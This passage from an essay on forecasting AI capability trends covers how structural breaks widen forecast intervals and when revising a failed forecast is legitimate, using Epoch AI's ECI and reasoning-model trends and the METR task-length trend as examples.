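This grows roughly with the cube of the horizon, faster than either term in the random-walk formula. Suppose the analyst in the example uses only the three new changes and sets p at one in 11 per half-year, because the record contains one break in 11 changes. The table shows how much the forecast's standard deviation increases.

| Horizon | Breaks typically change the yearly factor 2-fold | Breaks typically change it 5-fold |
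|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 16% |
| 3 years | 10% | 48% |
| 5 years | 18% | 76% |

These percentages are only a guide to the width of an interval. Most forecast periods will contain no break and a few will contain a large one, so the errors have fatter tails than usual. The analyst can simulate many future paths to get the interval's bounds directly.

The hard part is choosing p, because the ECI has had only one clear break in about three and a half years. If breaks arrive at random, a 90% confidence interval for their frequency runs from one in about 70 years to more than one a year. Breaks may also come in clusters, as they did in British inflation, so a long-run average could be too low in a turbulent period.

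A forecaster who bases an interval's width on Farmer and Lafond's hindcast errors for other technologies has already made some allowance for breaks and shouldn't add the full allowance again.

Epoch AI's interval for the next ECI record allows for uncertainty in the slope and for scatter around the line, but not for a later change in the slope. This makes little difference over a few months. If the trend had sped up by another 8 points a year in June 2026, it would be 4.5 points higher by January 2027, at about 174.5, which is still inside the published range of 166.2 to 176.4. After two years the difference would be 16 points, so the same method would give much too narrow a range.

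### When a revision is legitimate

Adding a break can make almost any failed forecast fit the new data. In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos called a revision to a theory progressive if it predicts something new and at least some of the new predictions come true, and degenerating if it only accommodates the failure. For example, when Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet. Observers used their calculations to find Neptune in 1846.

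Suppose the price of a capability falls 30-fold in a year, just outside the forecast's interval. The forecaster could call the year exceptional and change nothing else, which may be right but yields no new predictions. The forecaster could instead propose that developers have become better at distilling large models into small ones. That explanation makes two predictions that other people can check. The new cheap models should share unusual mistakes with larger models, and prices should have fallen less for capabilities that no large model had when developers trained the cheap ones.

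Epoch AI's separate line for reasoning models is partly progressive by this standard. It predicted later scores better than a single line on most measures, though Epoch AI chose it with hindsight. The exception was WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, and Epoch AI suggests this is because the test places unusual limits on attempts and tools. So far this explanation only accounts for a result that didn't fit. Epoch AI could test it by naming other benchmarks with similar limits and predicting that they would show no acceleration either.

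Dates can test an explanation too. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* considers why the length of tasks that AI can complete began to grow faster. It rules out training on human feedback, because OpenAI had released a model trained that way in 2022, long before the change. Step-by-step reasoning fits better, but the post's fitted line bends in February or March 2024, months before the first such model came out in September. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* weakens this objection, because it dates the same change to October 2024.

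Whatever explains the miss, the failed forecast has to stay on the record, and the new one should be judged only on later data, as with an amended registration. If the specimen forecast misses in December 2027 and its author refits the curve, the original forecast for December 2028 still stands alongside the new one.

A forecaster who revises after every miss will always have a current forecast with no misses. Readers should therefore score the whole sequence of forecasts, using whichever one was in force at the start of each period. The forecaster can also register the revision rule in advance, such as averaging over all windows every six months. Anyone can then test that rule on past data, including data from earlier breaks.
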